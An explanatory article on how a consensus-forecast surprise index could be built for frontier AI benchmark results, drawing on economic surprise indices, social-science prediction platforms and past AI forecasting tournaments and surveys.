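# Pre-release consensus forecasts and surprise indices for frontier AI evaluations

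## What would a surprise index for AI evaluations measure?

A surprise index summarises how far a series of published results differed from what forecasters expected. The idea comes from economics, where indices such as Citigroup's track whether official data come in above or below economists' predictions. A similar index could be built for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Forecasters would record the test scores they expected before each model's release, and the index would average the gaps between those forecasts and the published scores. As of December 2026 nobody appears to publish such an index for AI, though most of its parts exist.

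### What happens when a lab releases a model

Labs are the companies that train frontier AI models and decide when to release them and which results to publish. They test a model heavily before release. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems from real projects on GitHub, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. Labs also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or autonomous action. A lab normally publishes a system card with the model, a document that reports its test results and safety measures. Outside organisations also run tests, some before release and many after.

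Not all scores are published on release day. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people about the year's results, and its May update shows how untidy it can be to decide which published scores to count. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, months before releasing it, with a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2025 Forecasts* did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed one. The number of attempts is part of the test setup, along with the tools, prompts and computing budget a model gets, and the same model can score quite differently under a different setup.

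Other results from those months were non-numerical, partial or late. In the system card for Deep Research, a research agent released before o3, OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published results for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on five of the seven research tasks in its RE-Bench benchmark. On 8 May, o3 had already been released but still had no public score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

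### From a score to a surprise

Suppose a lab is about to release a model called Tern. Five forecasters write down what share of a 500-task programming benchmark they expect it to solve: 66%, 69%, 72%, 74% and 80%. Their consensus forecast is the combined forecast of the group, fixed before anyone knows the result. It is usually the median, which here is 72%. Tern then solves 390 tasks, or 78%. The surprise is the actual result minus the consensus forecast:

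78 − 72 = +6 percentage points

A positive surprise means that the model scored higher than the group expected. How large a surprise is depends on the test. If a model scores six points above the forecast on a benchmark that forecasters usually miss by about four points, dividing six by four gives a standardised surprise of +1.5, which can be compared with results from tests that use different scales. A surprise index is a weighted average of standardised surprises over a set of results or a period, such as all the tests of one model or all the releases in a quarter.

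If Tern had scored 72%, as the group expected, its surprise would have been zero, even if progress had been fast. For example, if the best earlier model had managed only 50%, the group would have correctly predicted a 22-point jump.

The published result used to calculate surprise can change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which analyzes the survey Binksmith and his co-authors ran, first gave the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, as 66.3%. An edit after publication raised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the surprise from 6.3 to 12.6 points. An index would therefore need a resolution rule for each question, set in advance, that specifies which published figure settles it and, ideally, how to handle corrections.

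### Why the score alone is not enough

Most published AI statistics describe the level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind one of the more careful ones, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks of different difficulty so that researchers can track progress for longer than any single benchmark allows. In January 2026, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the top model stood at 154 on this index and that the top score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. If the top score is 169 at that point, capability will have grown for another year at almost the full recent rate, but the surprise relative to her forecast will be zero.

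Levels and surprises came apart in the 2025 survey as well. These are the figures that Epoch AI gives for three of its benchmarks, with the surprise worked out from them:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Surprise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
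| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |

All three scores rose a great deal. FrontierMath rose about twentyfold with almost no surprise, while a 26-point gain on SWE-bench Verified fell short of forecasts. The small surprise on FrontierMath may partly reflect when people made their forecasts, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 while the survey was still open, and people who answered late already knew about much of the year's jump.

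A surprise index also depends on whose forecasts it uses. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined another forecasting panel and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Respondents to the 2025 survey had expected 40% by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The same results shocked one group but were roughly what the other expected, so a reading of the index means little unless one knows who the forecasters were.

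### Why memory is a poor substitute

One reason to collect forecasts before a release is that people asked afterward may not know whether it surprised them. In her January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra checked predictions she had registered in December 2024 and found that she had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. She felt she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but she couldn't check because she had registered no clear predictions then. Even her written forecast didn't include her reasons, so she had to reconstruct how she had arrived at her revenue number. She remembered misreading the question as one about total revenue over the year, when it asked about December's revenue multiplied by twelve. She concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline figure, in which case the misreading had done no harm.

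Informal remarks are also hard to grade. When Todd reviewed what he wrote in March 2025 about where current trends would lead by the end of 2026, he could say only that about three of his expectations were on track and "three or four" were too slow. His formal forecasts for the panel had a number and a date, so the size of each miss was clear.

Cotra had asked for such records in 2023. In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper, she argued that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine-learning researchers, most other people, and even superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. She had hard evidence for superforecasters from a contest on benchmark scores, in which they expected about 13% on a mathematics test and the best model reached 50%. The evidence for researchers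 was thinner because they rarely register predictions. It consisted of one researcher's written forecasts, two surveys of experts about AI milestones, and later remarks by people such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She asked researchers to register forecasts of what systems built on language models would be able to do over the next couple of years, both in the real world and on benchmarks, because badly underestimating near-term progress "could be very risky". One reader liked the idea and asked where to register forecasts.

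A better answer to that question was available by the end of 2024, when the survey behind the table above opened. The stated purpose of AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was to help people make sense of later progress by registering their expectations in advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, also took part in it. The group announced the next round in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, explaining that it had found it useful to register forecasts and compare them with what happened, and wanted to do so again.

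The group also uses dated predictions to adjust its later forecasts. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, and deliberately filled it with claims that could turn out false. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a procedure of writing down a concrete trajectory, waiting, estimating how fast reality is moving compared with it, and then shifting the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match. This only works if an early gap between the scenario and reality carries over into later years. The group does not assume it will, and adjusts its dates for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff.

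### Pace, forecasters or labs

A surprise index could measure the pace of AI progress, the quality of the forecasters or the conduct of the labs. A single reading, such as the 20-point surprise on Cybench in 2025, does not distinguish between them.

Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations that respondents had left and found two main causes of the surprise, apart from the obvious possibility that models became good at hacking faster than informed people expected. Some forecasters had relied on a general sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend, which is a fault in the forecasting. Many had also assumed that labs would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, since such scores invite scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore combined a prediction about what models could do with an incorrect prediction about what labs would publish.

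The survey also gave respondents an outdated baseline. Its materials listed 35% as the best Cybench score to date, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents who reasoned from the lower figure started ten points too low. This could account for a good part of the 20-point gap between forecast and result, though nobody has measured how much, so it would be rash to attribute the whole gap to unexpected AI progress. The final score of 82% reflects 32 tasks solved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 out of the 39 that Anthropic had reproduced. Counting the missing fortieth task as a failure would give 80%, which hardly changes the gap.

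Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* observes that a well-calibrated forecaster overestimates about as often as they underestimate. A good panel's surprises should therefore average near zero over many releases, however fast AI advances, because the panel has learned to expect fast advances. A positive average that lasts for years is mostly evidence about the forecasters, while a single large surprise from a panel with a good record is better evidence about the models. Both inferences assume that labs keep publishing in the same way. If a lab withholds a weak result, for example, it removes a negative surprise from the average.

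### What already exists

The nearest thing to a running index is the AI Futures Project's "pace of progress" multiplier, which compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. A value of 100% means progress is as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at roughly 65% in February 2026 and added a note in July raising the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if a new METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They called this "very unexpected" and moved their own forecasts earlier.

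These figures do much of what a surprise index would do, and people can follow them over time. But they measure progress against one team's scenario rather than a consensus forecast. Todd notes that the scenario was meant to show the most likely course of events and ran ahead of the team's own median. The multiplier also depends on the averaging method. The February figure averages over categories of prediction, while averaging over the individual predictions gives 75% (or 84% with the median), largely because seven of the fifteen were about computing power.

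Standing panels supply the consensus that the multiplier lacks. The largest is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and which Todd joined. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month, partly to see whose predictions prove accurate. It was still running in 2026, when *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a wave with questions on METR's time horizon. That metric is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. LEAP's published questions mostly concern calendar dates such as the end of 2030, and AI Digest's concern the end of the current year. Models released in March and October would both affect the same answer, so it can't show which of them was the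 surprise.

Other projects use "surprise" or similar terms for different quantities. The Metaculus essay covered nine fields of AI and counted progress as a surprise in two, "kinda" a surprise in one and no surprise in three. It left the other three open and had set no threshold beforehand. The Metaculus question *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* concerns a sudden change in forecasts, which can happen without any published score. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its predictions from the year before, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the ten made in 2025. The scorecard gives no size or direction for a miss, so misses cannot be averaged into an index.

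Only one of these efforts was tied to a particular release. Recall, an online prediction platform, gathered 7.8 million predictions before the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 were public, and Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future* compares them with the outcome. Participants expected GPT-5 to win about 72% of its comparisons and it won about 66%, a surprise of roughly −6 points. The exercise covered only one model, and Recall's users had helped write the tests. One test measured willingness to deceive, and GPT-5 won 24.4% of the time against an expected 72%. That gap lowered the average, although few people would see a less deceptive model as a sign of slow progress.

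## How do economists measure surprise in new data and research results?

The Citigroup Economic Surprise Index is one of the most widely used measures of how economic data compare with forecasts. Citi calculates versions for the United States, the euro area, Japan and other economies. More recently, social scientists have begun to collect forecasts of the outcomes of their own experiments.

### From a survey to an index

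Citi's index uses forecasts from Bloomberg, the financial data company, which surveys economists before each release. According to *Macroeconomic news and stock prices over the FOMC cycle* (McCoy, Modugno and colleagues, 2020), forecasters can submit a forecast one to two weeks ahead and change it until the official figure appears. Citi subtracts the median forecast from the published figure to get the surprise, then divides it by the standard deviation of past surprises in that series, a measure of how widely they have spread.

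Citi then gives a series more weight if a one-standard-deviation surprise in it moves exchange rates more just after the release, according to Bloomberg's definition of the index, which Boesler quotes in *The State Of The World As Seen Through Citi's Economic Surprise Indices*. The index covers a rolling three-month window, in which older surprises count for less "to replicate the limited memory of markets". The definition gives no figures for the weights or for how quickly they shrink as surprises age.

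The general formula, adapted from one that Caruso (2017) gives in *Surprise indexes and nowcasting*, adds up every release in the window:

Index today = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ × (Aᵢ − Mᵢ) ÷ σᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the published figure, Mᵢ the median forecast and σᵢ the standard deviation of past surprises in that series. The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of the series, and dᵢ is a discount that falls from 1 towards 0 as the release ages. Some versions divide the total by the sum of the weights to get an average.

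On 2 December 2022 the US government published its estimate of how many jobs employers outside farming had added in November. Vieira, in *Economic Surprises*, a study for the data company LSEG, gives the last consensus as 200,000 and the published figure as 263,000, so the surprise was +63,000 jobs. If the standard deviation of past payroll surprises is 75,000, which is an assumed figure, the standardised surprise is:

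63,000 ÷ 75,000 = +0.84

Within minutes the dollar rose from about 134.1 to 135.7 yen. Citi's weights reflect the usual size of such reactions. Payrolls should get a heavy weight, because Vieira found that they moved the dollar–yen rate more than any other US indicator did between 2009 and 2022.

Suppose the index contained only one other release, a manufacturing survey from a month earlier with a standardised surprise of −1.0. Assume also that payrolls have a weight of 1, the survey has a weight of 0.5, and every surprise loses half its influence each month. The index on 2 December is then:

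(1 × 1 × 0.84) + (0.5 × 0.5 × −1.0) = +0.59

A month later, if no new data have come out, both terms have halved and the index stands at about +0.3.

The size of a standardized surprise depends heavily on the standard deviation used. Payroll surprises during the pandemic sometimes exceeded 400,000 jobs, and Vieira left five of these outliers, out of 156 surprises, off her charts. If including such months raised the standard deviation to, say, 200,000 jobs, the December surprise would shrink from +0.84 to about +0.3.

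### Other weights and other forecasts

Weights taken from exchange rates measure what currency traders react to, which may differ from what matters most for the economy. Scotti (2016), in *Surprise and uncertainty indexes*, instead used a statistical model that estimates the underlying state of the economy from six indicators for the United States and five each for the euro area, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Each indicator's weight is its contribution to that estimate. In the United States, industrial production gets 35% on average and employment 30%, while GDP, which comes out late and only once a quarter, gets 4%. The weights also shrink as the data get older, and most are close to zero after about six months. The model determines how fast they shrink, whereas Scotti calls the discounting in Citi's index subjective.

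Scotti also reverses the sign for indicators such as the unemployment rate, where a higher number is bad news, so that a positive surprise is always good news for the economy. Recall's GPT-5 exercise did not do this, so its average fell when the model was less deceptive than expected.

Positive and negative surprises cancel out in an average, so Scotti built a second index, of uncertainty, that squares them first:

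Uncertainty = √(Σ wᵢ × sᵢ²)

In this formula, sᵢ is a standardised surprise and wᵢ includes the discount for age. Two equally weighted surprises of +1 and −1 give a surprise index of 0 but an uncertainty index of 1. The uncertainty index therefore distinguishes a panel that forecasts well from one that makes large errors in both directions.

McCoy and colleagues took their weights from a simpler source, the share of Bloomberg users who had set an alert for each release. That share was 99% for payrolls and 15% for wholesale trade sales. They rescaled the weights to the series available at the time, so they could add new series as Bloomberg began to survey them, up to a total of 94.

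The forecasts can come from a model too. Caruso used a nowcasting model, which estimates the current quarter's GDP growth as data arrive and produces an expected value for each coming release. He argues that such forecasts are transparent and free of mood, herding and strategic behaviour, and that they work for countries where nobody surveys economists. He then combined both kinds of forecast with both kinds of weight and measured how closely each of the four resulting indices moved with US share prices from quarter to quarter. These are the correlations with the S&P 500:

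| | Survey forecasts | Model forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from market reactions | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Weights from the model | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The index built entirely from the model did almost as well as the one built entirely from surveys and markets. Caruso (2019) concluded in *Macroeconomic news and market reaction* that traders and the model filter economic data in similar ways. But the 0.17 suggests that forecasts and weights that work well in one combination may work badly in another.

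The correlations don't show which forecasts were better. Caruso found that the model's forecasts used the available information more efficiently. Consistent with this, Scotti's tests rejected the efficiency of the Bloomberg consensus for about two-thirds of her 26 series. She still used the consensus because markets react to the public forecast, not to a better private one. An AI panel whose forecasts nobody trades on would need a different justification, most obviously its accuracy.

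### What the indices explain

McCoy and colleagues tested how well economic surprises explained movements in US share prices. They divided March 2003 to April 2020 into 137 periods between meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. After adjustment for the number of variables, changes in Citi's index explained about 6% of the variation in average daily returns. Their own two indices, one for economic activity and one for prices, together explained 20%, and adding Citi's index did not improve this result.

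Most of that 20% came from the activity index. When it was one standard deviation higher, share prices rose by about 2% more over a typical period of 33 trading days. Unexpectedly high inflation was associated with lower returns, so a single index that added the two kinds of surprise would have hidden part of the relationship.

These returns are from the same weeks as the surprises, so even the 20% is explained after the fact, not forecast. Cates (2021), in *The Power of Surprises*, compared Citi's global index with bond yields, share valuations and metal prices and found that they often moved together. He judged the index's forecasting power weak, although it occasionally moves before markets do.

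### Fading readings, thin panels and revised data

Surprise indices tend to return towards zero. After a run of good data, forecasters raise their expectations, so the next figures are less likely to beat them. Cates thought such a return was likely in April 2021, after a year in which data had repeatedly beaten expectations.

The other cause is arithmetic, as in the worked example above, where the index halved in a month without any news. Levkovich, then Citi's chief US equity strategist, described the return from extreme readings as inherent in the way Citi constructs its index (*Equity Strategy*, 2012). He expected the index to keep falling even though he saw no serious problem in the underlying data. Scotti points out that an index can also rise because an old negative surprise has lost weight, so readers need to check whether new data caused a movement.

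Forecasters sometimes take a long time to adjust. On 25 January 2011, the first estimate of UK growth for the previous quarter was −0.5%, while the consensus forecast had been +0.5%. Scotti's UK index fell sharply and stayed low until the second half of the year. Forecasters reportedly blamed temporary causes, including bad weather, the earthquake in Japan and the royal wedding. They kept expecting a recovery that did not appear in the data.

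Many consensus figures also rest on few forecasts. In 2022 UBS pointed out that Bloomberg's survey for German exports in March contained ten forecasts. The survey for French manufacturing production had three, which were far apart, and the median of three forecasts is one person's number. *Measures of Macroeconomic Shocks and Uncertainty for Asia-Pacific Economies* (Claus and Krippner, 2026) gives panel sizes for the monthly surveys of another company, Consensus Economics. The US panel ranged from 19 to 33 forecasters, but those for India and Indonesia fell as low as nine. Claus and Krippner consider the small panels usable because the members are professionals and averaging even a few forecasts helps.

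Economists also measure surprise before the actual figure is published, by tracking how much the average forecast for a year's growth or inflation changes from month to month. These changes should shrink as the year goes on because fewer months remain to forecast, so Claus and Krippner correct for this. AI surveys that ask about end-of-year scores probably need a similar correction.

Another drawback of a median is that it treats good and bad forecasters alike. LSEG sells an alternative, SmartEstimates, which it describes as better than the consensus. Vieira reports that SmartEstimates correctly predicted the direction of payroll surprises 61% of the time, and illustrates this with the 18 months to December 2022. If the 61% refers to those months, the predictions were right in 11 of 18, and coin tosses would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

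Published figures change as agencies revise them. UBS blames low response rates to official surveys for poor first estimates, which lead to larger and more frequent revisions. US retail sales for March 2022 first came in slightly below the consensus, but a later revision put them above almost every forecast. Surprise indices use the first figure, so they recorded a mild disappointment. Using the first figure makes sense for studying how markets reacted on the day, but it is misleading as a record of whether the economy did better than economists expected.

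In November 2025, Citi (2025) cited the highest reading of its global surprise index since April 2024 as evidence that world growth had improved. It presented the reading alongside a separate index of changes in the data themselves, a sensible precaution because a surprise index does not measure growth.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers who publish an experiment often hear that the result was obvious, and they usually have no record of what people expected. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed systematically collecting predictions before results are known. They argued that journals, which rarely publish null results (findings of no effect), might be more interested in one if experts had predicted a large effect. They also hoped that a long record would identify the best forecasters, whose predictions could help researchers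 choose which experiments to run.

A surprising result may mean that the experts were wrong, but Vivalt noted in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* that it can also indicate a flaw in the study's design.

To find out how best to ask for forecasts, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, ran a pilot in which 106 people predicted the effects of home visits in Mozambique, teacher training in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and food to poor households in Burkina Faso. The researchers randomly varied the example they showed first, the units, and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. None of these noticeably changed the average forecast, but the length of the slider did. People whose slider ran to 0.5 standard deviations in each direction predicted an average effect of 0.12, while those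 whose slider ran to 1.0 predicted 0.21. Only one person in the first group chose the maximum, so the shorter slider was not simply cutting off high answers.

The pilot also suggested that 15 to 30 forecasters would be enough for similar projects. That many people give a stable average, meaning another group of the same kind would produce a similar number, but the average could still be wrong.

DellaVigna and Vivalt opened the Social Science Prediction Platform in 2020. Researchers post a short survey that describes their study and asks what effect it will find. Forecasters answer independently. The platform's *FAQ* notes that in a prediction market they would see each other's guesses first, which could bias their own. According to BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*, the platform records when forecasts came in so that researchers can prove they collected them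 before the results were known. Researchers see the responses on a date set in advance. To keep people taking part, the platform has paid members of a forecasting panel $200 for six months if they forecast at least 80% of the projects posted. It now lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large and which small. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field made no difference. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

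The finding on confidence conflicts with an earlier experiment. DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016) asked 208 experts to predict how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task, and found that confidence was associated with somewhat greater accuracy, especially among non-experts. In both studies, expertise in the field didn't help and the average forecast was informative. In the 2016 experiment, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

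The average of expert forecasts can be useful and still be less accurate than a very simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared experts with simple models, including a "null model" that predicts a treatment will do nothing. In one comparison, 237 behavioural scientists each judged 14 randomised trials from a set of 126 run by two large US "nudge units", which test small changes designed to influence behaviour. The scientists did no better than the simple models. This is compatible with DellaVigna and Vivalt's result, because forecasters can rank treatments well and still expect too much from all of them. When they do, an ordinary result looks like a disappointment. Publishing a simple model's forecast alongside the consensus would make such overestimates easier to notice.

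### Why economic data are easier to forecast and compare

US payroll figures come out at 8:30 a.m. on a date announced in advance, so Bloomberg knows when to collect forecasts, and every forecaster is predicting the same number. Official statisticians publish that number whether it is good or bad, and they gain nothing by beating the consensus. Companies benefit from beating expectations and can give analysts guidance about their earnings beforehand. A lab releasing a model is more like a company in both respects, and it also chooses the release date.

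Economic indicators also keep much the same definitions for long enough to build up a history of surprises. McCoy and colleagues had 269 monthly payroll surprises going back to January 1998 and 1,165 weekly surprises for new unemployment claims, enough to calculate a standard deviation for each series. An experiment usually happens once, so it has no such history. The 2020 pilot could compare its studies only by expressing each effect in standard deviations of the outcome, which measure how much people or households differ rather than how far forecasters usually miss.

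AI benchmarks fall somewhere between economic data and research results. Many models are tested on the same benchmark, so surprises can accumulate, but a benchmark may not stay difficult for long. The best score on FrontierMath is already above 90%, so a new model can beat the forecast by only a few points, however capable it is.

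## How well have forecasting tournaments predicted AI benchmark scores?

Forecasters have been predicting AI benchmark scores in organised contests since about 2019. Their early forecasts were mostly too low, sometimes by a wide margin. Respondents to a large survey for 2025 came much closer on benchmarks but were far off on AI companies' revenue, and several forecasts for 2026 already look too low. The contests differ so much in participants and questions that the results do not form a single trend.

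### The early contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He asked superforecasters six questions about AI, including two on language-model benchmarks. One benchmark, MMLU, contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects from sources such as practice papers for graduate admission tests. The other, MATH, contains problems from mathematics competitions for strong high-school students.

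When the forecasters made their predictions, the best MMLU score was 44%. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected 57% by June 2022, and the best model reached 68%, a surprise of +11 points. On MATH, where the best score was about 7%, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The result was 50%, a surprise of +37 points.

The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, whose paper appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the paper had come out two days later, the surprise based on published scores would have been about −6 points, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. That timing doesn't affect the comparison with their longer-range forecast of 52% by 2025, which Minerva nearly reached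 three years early.

The 52% forecast in 2021 surprised Steinhardt by being so high, and he wasn't sure that his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. A simple extrapolation would probably have failed too, because the MATH paper had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger.

He did better the next time. In mid-2022 he registered his own forecasts for July 2023, and the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th. Two forecasts by one person who had just seen a large miss are weak evidence that researchers in general had learned to predict benchmarks. MMLU scores also had little room left to rise by then. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% that MMLU's creators estimated for human experts.

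A much larger set of questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to collect forecasts on AI progress through a tournament with prize money. The questions had deadlines between six months and more than six years away, and Metaculus combined the individual forecasts with a proprietary formula. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares those answers with the combined forecast at the time each question closed.

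Prieto looked up the percentile at which each result fell in the group's forecast. If a group's forecasts are neither too high nor too low overall, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. The 69 results were consistent with an even spread, but there were differences between subjects. Benchmark results tended to fall in the upper percentiles, which means forecasters underestimated them. Forecasters tended to overestimate computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

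An index that averaged all these questions would therefore have been near zero, even though forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other things. Economists who study share prices have had the same problem, and McCoy and colleagues kept economic activity and inflation in separate indices.

The overestimates are harder to interpret than the underestimates. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the machines near the top don't have the graphics chips that labs use to train AI models. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Prieto acknowledges that it isn't clear how such measures relate to AI progress.

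The tournament forecasts were not very accurate. Metaculus's log score gives zero to a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of them scored zero or less. Forecasts that were too optimistic were often much too optimistic. Results fell below the group's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas a well-calibrated group would see four times as many results in the second range as in the first.

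The prize money doesn't seem to have helped much. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a smaller series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, which averaged 1.77 on its numerical questions, though there were only eleven of them. Questions in the prize tournament attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters, and forecasts were no more accurate on the questions with more participants. This fits DellaVigna and colleagues' finding that 15 to 30 people are enough for a stable average in social science.

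### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a direct comparison between specialists and superforecasters. It brought together 169 people from the two groups to forecast threats to humanity, and its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Most of its 172 questions concern later decades or have not yet resolved, but 38 have, including four about AI. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

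| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters'. Steinhardt thought that machine-learning researchers had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU in this tournament. That is fair for the experts, who gave a roughly one-in-four chance to something that then happened, but not for the superforecasters, who gave it less than one in ten.

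The experts may have been closer because they knew more about AI, or because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The climate questions make the second explanation more plausible, because climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

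Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

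The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly in those years, and a no-change forecast for MATH, for example, would have been very wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the panel on AI benchmarks, but it is another reason to publish a simple forecast alongside the consensus.

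The tournament also suggests that letting forecasters confer may make their predictions less accurate. Both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, found this baffling and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who had looked at the tournament's full report replied that the experts began with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs only a little. If Cotra was right about spending, the experts would have done better to keep their first answers.

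### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open to anyone and drew a different group of respondents. The organisers promoted it on Twitter and through their mailing list and own networks, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Of the 421 respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

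Respondents could skip any question, so between 317 and 380 people answered each of the ones below. Each gave a median, and many added an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The survey's combined forecast was the median of the individual medians. These are Epoch AI's figures, with the surprises worked out from them:

| Measure | Best value at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | Surprise | 80% intervals that contained the result |
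|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 77% |
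| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn | 58% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast mostly right on benchmarks, except on Cybench. That judgment now looks a little generous, because the later correction to OSWorld turned a fairly close forecast into a second large miss. The average surprise on the four benchmarks scored in percentages was about +6.6 points, still far smaller than the surprise on MATH in the 2021 contest.

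The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was largely luck. Three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3, which was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered by then. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. About a third of respondents answered before and two-thirds after, which put the overall median almost exactly on the result. A different mix of early and late answers could have made it clearly too low or too high.

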